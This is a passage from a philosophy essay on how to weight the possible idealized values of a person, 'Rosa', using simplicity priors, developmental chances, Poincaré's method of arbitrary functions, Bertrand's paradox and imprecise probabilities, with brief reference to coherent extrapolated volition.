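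The best answer is that Rosa may already hold herself to this standard. Suppose she would pay for her niece's training but not her nephew's, and can find no difference between them that matters to her. She might then decide that the exception is arbitrary and drop it. A subjectivist can count this as a reason because it comes from Rosa's own attitudes. It also suggests measuring simplicity in a language based on her own concepts, since which exceptions look arbitrary to her depends on those concepts.

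But this makes simplicity one of the things Rosa cares about, alongside her niece and the sea, and she may not care about it much. Her preference for simplicity also applies to her values rather than to the procedures that produce them. Full information is a short instruction that could leave her with very complicated values. A taste for simple principles also doesn't give us a reason to halve a procedure's weight for every extra bit. If we divided it by three instead, the odds of 8 to 1 would become 27 to 1.

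Another argument for favoring short procedures is that they give a designer less room to tailor them, because every extra bit is a choice that somebody could have made to steer the result. This argument applies to the procedures directly and doesn't require any truth about values, though it does require that they be written in a language the designer didn't choose. It gives good reason to distrust a procedure full of special clauses. But a procedure might also be long because it takes into account the details of Rosa's life, and a penalty on length would lower its probability too.

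## Using the chances of how a person would actually develop

In all these proposals, someone has to choose the weights or the scheme that produces them. We could try to base the weights on facts about the world instead, weighting each self Rosa might become by her chance of becoming it. If she has a 70 percent chance of growing into someone who puts family first and a 30 percent chance of growing into an adventurer, F gets a weight of 0.7 and A gets 0.3.

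These weights don't change when we split the options. If we distinguish adventurers who prefer the Baltic from those who prefer the Atlantic, their chances still add up to 0.3. The weights also depend on what Rosa is like now, which should appeal to a subjectivist.

### Spread in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky already attaches chances to extrapolated wishes. Someone might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 percent chance of wanting one. In the last case, the person's volition has "spread". The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, facts nobody knows, or calculations too hard to carry out. Quantum randomness would make the 30 percent an objective chance. Otherwise, it reflects the predictor's limits, and a better predictor might replace it with 0 or 100 percent.

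However, Yudkowsky doesn't use these chances as weights in a lottery. When the spread is large, he wants the AI to leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. If a volition is too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should not guess. In its early stages, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

Spread also weakens the case for doing something more than it weakens the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A lottery weighted by the same chances would favour cheesecake four times in five.

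On this approach, an AI could warn Rosa about a rotten hull, because nearly all her later selves would want the warning, but it would leave her to choose between a sound boat and her niece's training. Arbital similarly lets people choose their own pizza toppings when their extrapolated wishes disagree. But if two people want different juices, a helper can bring only one, and there is no juice they both like, it suggests flipping a coin "or something". Waiting is a good policy as long as little is lost by it. If the boat will be sold tomorrow, waiting amounts to deciding against the boat.

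### Which chances to use

If we do need weights and take them from Rosa's chances, they depend on the starting moment we choose. Her niece will hear on Tuesday whether she has a place at nursing school. If she gets it, Rosa has a 90 percent chance of ending with F, and if she doesn't, a 30 percent chance. On Monday, when the two results are equally likely, Rosa's chance of F is 60 percent. By Tuesday evening it is either 90 or 30 percent. A designer who knows the result before choosing the starting moment can pick whichever of the two days' numbers she prefers, and each is a real chance that Rosa had at some point.

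We can't avoid this choice by describing Rosa and her surroundings in complete detail. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a complete description gives one later self a chance of 1. To get chances between 0 and 1, we have to describe the starting state loosely enough to cover several possible states, and then choose a probability distribution over them.

We also have to choose the surroundings in which the person develops. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, because people predictably interact with others. But even among her usual friends, Rosa's choices may depend on trivial things. Suppose she has to decide how her ideal selves will settle their disagreements, and she would have them vote on wet days and bargain on dry ones. Her choice also depends on what she had for breakfast, and on which books she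 has read and in what order. If we ask her which choice best represents her real plan, her answer depends on the weather too.

Suppose voting leads to F and bargaining leads to A. F gets a weight of 2/3 if Rosa lives where it rains two days in three, and 1/7 if she lives where it rains one day in seven. Both weights are based on facts about the world, but it is hard to believe that what she should value depends on the local rainfall.

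Finally, we have to decide which changes count as idealizing, such as learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Rosa might read a good book, but she might also have a stroke, meet a persuasive swindler or develop a drinking problem, and a distribution over her possible futures would include all of these. Arbital makes this point about whole civilizations. We can't just ask an AI to predict what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI would affect the answer, and because people might by then have accidentally made themselves mindlessly blissful while modifying their own brains.

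But many of these improvements will never happen. Yudkowsky imagines inserting new knowledge into someone's mind, having the person think for a year, or seeing what the person believes after fifty more years of growing up. The chances are then hypothetical and depend on how the change happens. Perhaps Rosa has a 70 percent chance of F if she learns the facts from books over ten years, and a 40 percent chance if she wakes up already knowing them. Both numbers may be facts about her, but we still have to choose between them.

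### Poincaré's wheel

In some cases, though, the starting distribution hardly matters. The classic example comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was dissatisfied with the principle of indifference. *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) quotes him as saying that we can declare cases equally probable by convention, but must justify the convention before we apply the result.

Poincaré considered the probability that a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black, stops on red after someone spins it hard. In the passage that John Norton translates in *Poincare arbitrary functions*, Poincaré takes the distribution of the initial speed to be entirely unknown. But a slightly harder push makes the wheel stop at the next sector, which is the other colour. If the distribution is reasonably smooth, neighbouring sectors have nearly equal probabilities, so red and black do too. This argument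 became known as the method of arbitrary functions. According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), Johannes von Kries had the idea earlier but gave no precise proof.

To apply it to Rosa, suppose that her endpoint depends on the temperature of her kitchen on the morning she starts reflecting. Let x be this temperature, rescaled so that 15°C is 0 and 25°C is 1, and let p be the probability density of x. Suppose also that the range from 0 to 1 consists of an even number N of bands, each of width w = 1/N, that lead alternately to F and A.

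We can pair each F band with the A band that follows it. In pair k, let Mₖ be the highest value of p and mₖ the lowest. Each of the two bands has a probability between mₖw and Mₖw, so their probabilities differ by at most (Mₖ − mₖ)w. Adding up all the pairs gives

|P(F) − P(A)| ≤ w Σ (Mₖ − mₖ) ≤ wV.

Here V is the total variation of p, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. The second inequality holds because p has to rise or fall by at least Mₖ − mₖ within pair k. Since P(F) and P(A) add up to 1, P(F) is half as far from 1/2 as it is from P(A). Therefore

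|P(F) − 1/2| ≤ wV/2.

With 100 bands, each a tenth of a degree wide, w is 0.01. Suppose p rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 2 at 20°C, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 25°C. Its total variation is 2 + 2 = 4, so F's chance must be within 0.01 × 4/2 = 0.02 of one half. In fact it is exactly one half, because A's slight advantage where p rises cancels F's slight advantage where p falls.

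The two endpoints don't have to be equally likely. If every F band is twice as wide as the A band next to it, F's chance is close to 2/3 for any sufficiently smooth distribution. Strevens calls this proportion the "strike ratio" in *Probability Out Of Determinism*.

### A hundred bands or a single threshold

Narrow bands also make the choice of scale much less important. Suppose Rosa applies the principle of indifference to x, x² or x³. The three uniform distributions give these chances of F, with the coldest band leading to F:

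| What is uniform | 2 bands | 10 bands | 100 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x² | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| x³ | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.4925 |

The sum in the first row gives a gap of 0.05 between x and x² with ten bands. The gap is 0.25 with two bands and 0.005 with a hundred. Changing the scale stretches some parts of the range more than others, but it stretches narrow neighbouring bands by almost the same factor, so neither endpoint gains much.

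Two bands are separated by a single threshold, here at 20°C. The probability of each band then depends entirely on the input distribution, because a smooth density can put almost all its weight on either side of the threshold. Rosa's case also had a single threshold, since her endpoint changed after 100 years of reflection.

Longer development could turn a threshold into many narrow bands. Suppose each year doubles the effect of a small initial difference, and so doubles the number of bands. The two bands on either side of a single threshold would become 128 after six years. Spinning a wheel faster also narrows the ranges of speed that lead to each colour. As the speed increases without limit, the probability of red approaches its strike ratio for any distribution that has a density. But Strevens doubts that we can learn much about a real wheel from this limit, since nobody spins one that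 fast.

For any finite number of bands, the method needs some assumption about how smooth the density is. Jeremy Butterfield points out in *Less is Different* (2011) that however many sectors a wheel has, a sufficiently "wiggly" density makes one colour almost certain. For Rosa, a density near 2 on every F band and near 0 on every A band would make F almost certain. Making a scale uniform would have the same effect if the scale stretched all the F bands and squeezed all the A bands. A simple but extreme formula can also cause trouble. With 100 bands, making x¹⁰⁰ uniform gives F a chance of only about 0.27. So we still have to judge which scales are reasonable, but the choice between x and x² now makes little difference.

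The method also fails when someone can control the process precisely. Strevens imagines a trickster who can spin a wheel precisely enough to get red 75 percent of the time. A designer with a good enough thermostat in Rosa's kitchen could get the result they wanted more often than that.

### Where the input probabilities come from

De Canson (2022) makes the strongest philosophical criticism in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*. The method starts with a probability distribution over initial conditions, but the mathematics doesn't determine what those probabilities mean. Someone's degrees of belief about the kitchen yield a degree of belief about Rosa's endpoint, and frequencies yield a frequency. De Canson accepts that the result is robust, meaning that it barely changes when the input does, but denies that robustness makes it objective.

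Defenders of the method disagree about what its inputs should be. Strevens uses the frequencies of actual initial conditions, together with the facts that keep their distribution smooth, such as the physiology of the people who spin wheels. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, uses reasonable initial degrees of belief. Jacob Rosenthal defines an outcome's probability as the proportion of possible initial states that lead to it, provided the proportion is about the same in every region of those states that isn't too small. His definition still requires a way to measure the size of these regions.

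If Rosa wants real chances for a lottery, frequencies are more suitable than beliefs. The temperature of her kitchen has varied from morning to morning, and its distribution is probably smooth. But she will start reflecting on only one of those mornings. De Canson notes that if the reference class contains only the actual spin of a wheel, the actual speed has probability 1 and the smoothness condition fails. We therefore have to treat Rosa's morning as one of many and decide which others belong with it. This choice matters little if every plausible class of mornings has a smooth distribution of temperatures.

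### Values that depend on a tenth of a degree

A drawback of this method is that it works for Rosa only if a change of a tenth of a degree in the kitchen's temperature can turn someone who would devote herself to her family into someone who would go to sea. Idealization was supposed to explain why something is valuable *for her*. If the kitchen's temperature determines which endpoint she reaches, there is little reason to regard that endpoint as her own value.

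If her present attitudes did settle the matter, the endpoint would be stable. Every temperature might lead to F, for example, and she wouldn't need the method. In a mixed case, suppose the coldest 30 percent of the range always leads to F, and above that, narrow bands that lead to F alternate with narrow bands that don't. F's chance is 0.65 if x is uniform and about 0.55 if x² is. The difference comes almost entirely from the stable region, where F has the best claim to be hers, because the choice of scale barely changes F's share of the narrow bands.

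Yudkowsky accepts that small things may shape humanity's future, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window. Such influences may be impossible to prevent, but a future isn't more valuable because a bird's chirp would lead to it.

The best reply is that the kitchen's temperature only selects among the endpoints that Rosa's character makes possible, and her character also determines how wide their bands are. Any fair lottery lets something trivial decide, which keeps out the designer's preferences. On this view, the proportions are Rosa's own, even though no single endpoint is. If F's bands are twice as wide as A's, her dispositions favour family by two to one, and we can use those weights in a lottery or an average.

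This reply is convincing only if the widths reflect what she cares about. Rosa's bands might be wide because of a quirk in how her brain responds to heat. One test is to change something she regards as a reason. If the F bands widen when she learns how much her niece wants to be a nurse, the proportions are at least responding to her concerns. But if wearing a thicker jumper widens them just as much, following the proportions is no better than tossing a coin.

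## Averaging over distributions, or keeping a whole set of them

Rosa still has no reason to prefer one scale for the length of her reflection. Her chance of reflecting for more than 100 years, and so of ending with the adventurous values A, was 0.90 with a uniform distribution over years, 0.33 with one over the logarithm of years and 0.009 with one over the rate. She could average the three answers with equal weights, which gives 0.41. A device that picks one of the scales at random and then draws a length uniformly on that scale gives her the same chance.

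But the average of 0.41 depends on which scales are on the list. Adding the square root of years, which gives 0.71 on its own, raises the average to 0.49. Adding months instead raises it to 0.54, even though uniform months and uniform years are the same distribution.

Instead of listing scales, Rosa could try including every power of T, the length in years. Making T^k uniform gives years when k is 1, the square root when k is 1/2 and the rate when k is −1, with the logarithm used when k is 0. But then she needs a distribution over k. The chance she gives to T exceeding 100 averages about 0.39 if k is uniform between −1 and 1, but about 0.67 if k is uniform between 0 and 1.

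The order of the steps matters too. Suppose Rosa decides that she should reflect for more than ten years. If she removes lengths of ten years or less from each scale and then averages, her chance is 0.50. If the device instead draws a scale and a length, and starts again whenever the length is ten years or less, her chance is 0.71. Starting again gives more weight to uniform years, because they produce a length of ten years or less under 1 percent of the time, while the uniform rate does so 90 percent of the time.

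### Averaging over every distribution

A more ambitious idea is to average over all possible distributions. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, tried this for Bertrand's random chord. They split the question into an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. The easy problem is to say what someone throws at the circle: a stick, two pebbles that land on the circumference, or one pebble that marks the chord's midpoint. The hard problem is to say what "at random" means once we know the object.

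Their answer to the hard problem starts from the fact that a stick's path is fixed once it leaves the thrower's hand. The randomness must therefore lie in the throw, so they applied indifference to ways of throwing instead of to chords. Each way of throwing corresponds to a distribution over chords, and they called the average over all these distributions the *universal average*.

Since there are infinitely many distributions, they began with a finite number. They cut the range of positions into n equal cells and considered every distribution that spreads its probability evenly over some of the cells and gives the others nothing. There are 2ⁿ − 1 of these, because each cell is either in or out and at least one must be in. With three cells, there are seven. The first cell has probability 1 in one, 1/2 in two, 1/3 in one and 0 in three, so its average is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/7 = 1/3, and so is the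 average for each of the other two cells. The average is uniform for every n, and they defined the universal average as the limit as n grows. The universal average reproduces Bertrand's three answers, one for each kind of object.

They also considered someone who first chooses one of the three objects at random. The chance of a long chord is then (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.36. Like Rosa's 0.41, this is correct for a device that works that way, but adding a fourth object that gave a different chance would change it.

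### The regress

Shackel had already considered indifference over methods in 2007, under the name "metaindifference", and argued that it brings the paradox back. To average over distributions, we need a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over distributions. There are infinitely many of these, and none is obviously the uniform one. If we apply indifference to them, we need a third-order distribution, and so on without end. Rosa took the first steps of this regress when she went from lengths to scales and then to powers.

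Shackel returned to the subject in the 2024 book, in one chapter on the universal average and another on meta-indifference. As Sassoli de Bianchi summarizes the criticisms, Shackel thinks nothing justifies using cells of equal length, distributions with only two heights, or equal weights. The limit also seems to add nothing, because the average is already uniform for every n. Finally, the result depends on how one describes the chords.

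Sassoli de Bianchi replies that we don't need a unique second-order distribution if all the acceptable ones have the same average. To be acceptable, a second-order distribution must treat stretches of equal length alike. If we cut the range into equal pieces and reorder them, with each piece keeping its probability, we turn one distribution into another. A second-order distribution is *invariant under rearrangement* if no such reordering changes it.

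We can prove that every second-order distribution with this property averages to the uniform distribution. Let the range run from 0 to 1, and cut it into n equal cells, where n is a power of 2. Let mᵢ be the probability that a randomly selected distribution gives to cell i.

1. Swapping cells i and j exchanges mᵢ and mⱼ. Since the swap doesn't change the second-order distribution, mᵢ and mⱼ must have the same average.
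2. The probabilities of the n cells add up to 1 in every distribution, so their averages also add up to 1. Each average is therefore 1/n.
3. The averaged distribution gives the first j cells a total probability of j/n, which is their share of the range.
4. Any other point x lies between two neighbouring cell boundaries, so the probability of falling below x lies between the values at those boundaries. As the cells get smaller, both values approach x. The probability of falling below x is therefore x, which makes the averaged distribution uniform.

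For example, suppose a distribution gives four cells probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These can be arranged in 24 orders, and each cell gets each number in six of them, so each cell's average probability is 0.25. The proof works for distributions of any shape and doesn't need a limit over n in the definition of the average. It also allows unequal weights, as long as rearranged versions of the same distribution have equal weight. Of the three restrictions, it needs only the equal length of the cells.

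Some natural ways of choosing a distribution at random don't meet this condition. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, revisits Aerts's 1998 calculation, which amounts to picking two points in the range at random and then a third at random between them. This favours the middle of the range, because points near the ends rarely lie between the first two. If Rosa picked her length this way, measuring in years, her chance of passing 100 years would be 0.96 instead of 0.90.

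### How much averaging is left

The invariance condition leaves little to average. Sassoli de Bianchi shows that if we exclude distributions that give positive probability to an exact length, the only second-order distribution that meets the condition is the one that always selects the uniform distribution. Without that exclusion, others also meet it. The simplest picks a length uniformly at random and gives it probability 1.

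If the device serves only Rosa, it doesn't matter which of these second-order distributions it uses, because her chance depends only on the average. But suppose it selects a distribution once and then uses that distribution to draw separate lengths for Rosa and Tom. Let p be each person's chance of passing 100 years, and let β be the probability that the two lengths are exactly equal. By a formula that Sassoli de Bianchi derives for repeated quantum measurements, the chance that both pass 100 years is

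p² + βp(1 − p).

With uniform years, p is 0.90. If the device always selects the uniform distribution, β is 0 and the chance that both pass is 0.81. If it picks a single length for everybody, β is 1 and the chance is 0.90. So a designer who draws lengths for a whole population also has to decide how strongly to correlate people's results, because the average doesn't determine this.

### Why stretching rules out every distribution

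Rearranging the pieces doesn't change their lengths. To remove the dependence on scale, we would also have to allow stretching and squeezing. The interval from 1 to 10 years takes up less than 1 percent of Rosa's range when measured in years, but a third of it on a logarithmic scale.

Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no probability distribution stays the same under all such changes. In outline, suppose one did, and divide the range into thirds. We can swap any two thirds, so all three have the same probability, c. We can also squeeze the first two thirds into the first third and stretch the last third to fill the rest, so the first two thirds together must also have probability c. But their probabilities add up to 2c, so c is 0, and the whole range has probability 0 instead of 1.

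No second-order distribution can stay the same under all these changes either, because its average would then stay the same too, and we have just seen that no distribution does.

So we need a notion of size before we can average. Rosa can treat equal numbers of years alike, or equal steps of the logarithm or of the rate. Depending on her choice, the average over all distributions gives one of the three answers she was trying to combine.

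The two sides partly agree. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that the 2014 paper's argument that simple distributions can approximate all others was faulty, and offers a repair. He also accepts that there is no natural uniform distribution over all distributions, and that different descriptions of the chords can give different averages. Shackel allowed in 2007 that some other notion of metaindifference might escape his argument, though he asked whether it would be useful.

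The remaining dispute is whether the notion of size is arbitrary. Sassoli de Bianchi thinks the physical situation determines it. For sticks, only one measure on the lines of the plane, up to a constant factor, stays the same when we rotate or shift the plane, and it gives the answer 1/2. He considers it "largely a matter of taste" whether to say that this solves the paradox or that Bertrand's question was incomplete.

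I think the theorem usefully stops the regress for people who already agree on sizes, because they no longer need to argue about which distributions to include or how to weight them. But it doesn't help people who disagree about sizes, which was the original problem. To use years for Rosa, we would still need a reason to think that the tenth year of reflection counts as much as the nine-hundredth.

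The same is true of lists of procedures. If a second-order distribution stays the same whenever we exchange two entries on the list, its average gives every entry the same probability. But we can't determine by exchanging entries whether narrow and wide reflective equilibrium count as one entry or two. Splitting an entry has the same effect as stretching a piece of the range.

### Ignorance without probabilities

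Another response is to stop looking for a single distribution. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, finds two ideas in Keynes's principle. One is that we should treat options alike if we have no reason to prefer any of them, which Norton considers a truism. The other is that treating them alike means giving them equal probabilities, and he blames this idea for the paradoxes.

One of his examples is a diamond-shaped checkerboard with 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Someone has chosen one of the squares. If we are indifferent among the five rows, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But if we are indifferent among the five columns, the middle column has a probability of 1/5. The board looks the same when we turn it on its side, so we have no reason to prefer rows to columns.

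Norton proposes that a completely ignorant person should give the same degree of support, I, to every outcome that is neither logically certain nor logically impossible. An outcome then has the same support as its negation and as each of its parts. For Rosa, "1 to 10 years", "10 to 100 years" and "1 to 100 years" would all have support I. These degrees of support can't be probabilities. The first two outcomes make up the third, so I would have to equal 2I, which means I is 0. But the probabilities of "at most 100 years" and "more than 100 years" must add up to 1, so I would also have to be 1/2.

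Norton argues that an outcome doesn't deserve more support just because it covers a larger range. His example is the wavelength and frequency of light, which multiply to 1 in suitable units. Wavelengths above 1 fill an infinite range and wavelengths below 1 a finite one. If we describe the same light by its frequency, the first range becomes finite and the second infinite.

The philosopher Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference in 2010, drew the opposite conclusion from a puzzle of this kind. We can adapt his argument to Rosa. On the scale of years, "1 to 10 years" and "10 to 19 years" are equally long, so her evidence seems to support them equally. On the logarithmic scale, the same is true of "1 to 10 years" and "10 to 100 years". Her evidence would then support "10 to 19 years" as strongly as "10 to 100 years", which is absurd because the second range contains all of the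 first plus another 81 years.

The argument doesn't involve probabilities, so White concluded that the principle of indifference doesn't cause the problem. He thought we must have misjudged the evidence, and that at least one of the two pairs is not really balanced.

Norton accepts the conclusion that White found absurd. Others reject the step that joins the two comparisons, because they hold that two options can each be balanced against a third without being balanced against each other. Norton also describes a more cautious view, on which we refuse to compare outcomes that exclude each other but still rank a whole above its parts. Rosa could then say that "10 to 100 years" has more support than "10 to 19 years", and decline to compare either with "1 to 10 years". *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails.

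Even if White is right, Rosa would still have to find out which of her judgements is mistaken, and she can't use the principle of indifference to do that. Norton similarly objects to limiting the principle to cases that meet some condition, because we may not know whether the condition holds.

### Keeping a set of distributions

Under Norton's proposal, a completely ignorant person can't even say that the longer range is more likely. A less drastic option is to keep using probabilities but represent a person's beliefs by a *set* of distributions. The philosopher James Joyce defended this view in 2010. Its supporters often call such beliefs imprecise.

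Joyce's main argument is that a single distribution can be far more definite than the evidence justifies. Suppose we know nothing about how a coin is biased, and we treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely too. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, slightly more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubted that anyone who knows nothing about the coin could be justified in holding such an exact opinion.

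Suppose an engineer has already drawn the length of Rosa's reflection, and Rosa has no idea how. If she keeps the distributions from all three scales, she can say only that her probability of passing 100 years is between 0.009 and 0.90. When she learns something, she updates each distribution separately, which is the standard rule according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. If she learns that the length is more than ten years, the three probabilities become 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. Because she doesn't average the distributions, she doesn't have to weight the scales or choose whether to average before or after learning this.

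The bounds also depend less on the list than the average does. Adding the square root of years doesn't change them, because 0.71 lies between them. But adding the square of the length and the square of the rate widens them to 0.0001 and 0.99. If Rosa allows every power, the bounds get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so someone still has to decide which distributions are too extreme to include.

Carr (2019) argues that imprecise beliefs therefore face the same worry about arbitrariness that was supposed to motivate them. Carr proposes that people should instead have precise probabilities that reflect their uncertainty about what to believe. Rosa, for example, could give each scale a probability of being the right one to use. If she makes the three probabilities equal, she gets 0.41 again.

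Joyce's view also faces a technical difficulty. He holds that we should judge beliefs by their accuracy, meaning how close they are to the truth. For precise probabilities, there are scoring rules under which everyone expects their own probability to score better than any other. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a theorem that no rule does this for imprecise probabilities, and conclude that Joyce can't hold both views. The objection matters for Rosa's beliefs about what the engineer did, but it matters less for choosing the scale of a new lottery, because a subjectivist doesn't think there is a correct scale to be accurate about.

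### White's coin

White's best-known objection to sets uses a fair coin. Suppose Tom has seen the length the engineer drew. He covers both sides of the coin with paper and writes "over 100 years" on one and "100 years or less" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. Rosa can't see which side is heads. Tom tosses the coin, and it lands with "over 100 years" facing up.

Rosa now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the length is over 100 years, so she must have the same attitude to both claims. White argued that she learns nothing about the length from the toss, since both labels were equally likely to come up. He also thought that seeing the label gives her no reason to change her probability of heads, which was 1/2. So her probability that the length is over 100 years must now be 1/2, and it must have been 1/2 before the toss as well. The principle of indifference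 gives the same answer, since she has no reason to favor either possibility.

A person with a set of distributions gets a different result. In the following table, each row is one member of Rosa's set.

| Uniform quantity | Length is over 100 years | Heads, before she looks | Heads, if "over 100 years" is up | Heads, if "100 years or less" is up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
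| Logarithm | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rate | 0.009 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.991 |

Rosa's probability of heads starts at exactly one half and spreads into a range whichever label she sees. Philosophers call this *dilation*. It seems strange because she knows before looking that it will happen. Suppose she is offered a bet that wins her $15 if the coin landed heads and loses her $10 if it landed tails. Before she looks, the bet has an expected gain of $2.50 under every distribution in her set. After she looks, it has an expected loss under some of them, so she might want to avoid looking.

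Joyce replied that the label is relevant to how the coin landed, because it ties heads to a question Rosa knows very little about. She has learned something, but she can't tell whether it favours heads or tails. The table supports this reply. Someone whose only distribution is the logarithmic one would also change her probability of heads, from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, and nobody thinks a precise probability of 1/3 is irrational in itself. The label leaves the probability of heads unchanged only for someone who initially gave the longer length a probability of 1/2. So White's premise that the label is irrelevant comes close to assuming his conclusion.

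Looking at the whole set also helps, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that its bounds alone leave out information. Under each distribution in the set, the expected probability of heads after the toss is one half. For uniform years, for instance, the average of 0.90 and 0.10 is 0.50. The distributions all give heads the same probability before Rosa looks, and different probabilities afterward because they assign different probabilities to the length. This explains the spread, but Rosa still has to decide what to do about the bet.

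### What a set can decide

Adam Elga, another critic of imprecise beliefs, made this difficulty about action more serious. Suppose someone offers Rosa two bets, one right after the other. In the first, she loses $10 if her length is over 100 years and wins $15 otherwise. In the second, she wins $15 if it is over 100 years and loses $10 otherwise. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But the first bet has an expected loss under some distributions in her set, and the second has one under others. If she may refuse any bet that has an expected loss under at least one distribution, she may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

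A sharp probability would prevent this, since at any single probability at least one of the bets has a positive expected value. Elga argued that no plausible rule for acting on a set of probabilities does as well. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's argument fails. A natural response is that Rosa should consider the bets together if she knows both are coming, because the pair has a positive expected value under every probability in her set.

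A set of distributions can also narrow down real choices. Suppose Rosa wants to rate her options by averaging over F and A, and again assume that their scales are comparable. She can pay for her niece's training, buy the boat, or pay for part of the training and share a boat with Tom.

| Option | Rating by F | Rating by A | Average, uniform years | Average, uniform logarithm | Average, uniform rate |
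|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the training | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Buy the boat | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Share | 7 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

Sharing ranks above buying the boat under every distribution in the set, even though buying it ranks higher under A alone. Rosa can therefore rule out buying the boat without choosing a scale. But she can't use the set to choose between sharing and paying for the whole training, because sharing ranks higher under uniform years and logarithms, while the training ranks higher under the uniform rate.

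When the distributions in the set disagree, a person can sometimes wait, look for more evidence or leave the question open. Rosa's device can't, because a chance of "between 0.009 and 0.90" doesn't specify a mechanism. Rosa could ask Tom to choose the scale and keep it secret. Her beliefs might remain imprecise, but the device would use the distribution Tom picked.

Rosa could get a single chance from the set in several ways. She could average its members, which gives 0.41. She could take the midpoint of the bounds, about 0.455, which minimizes the greatest distance from any member. The midpoint doesn't change if she adds the square root of years, but it rises to 0.495 if she adds the square of the length and the square of the rate. She could also just pick one of the distributions.

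This last step matters more when the bounds are far apart. Rosa's are 0.009 and 0.90, so whoever chooses from the set can largely decide whether she goes to sea. If they were 0.48 and 0.52, it would matter little who chose.
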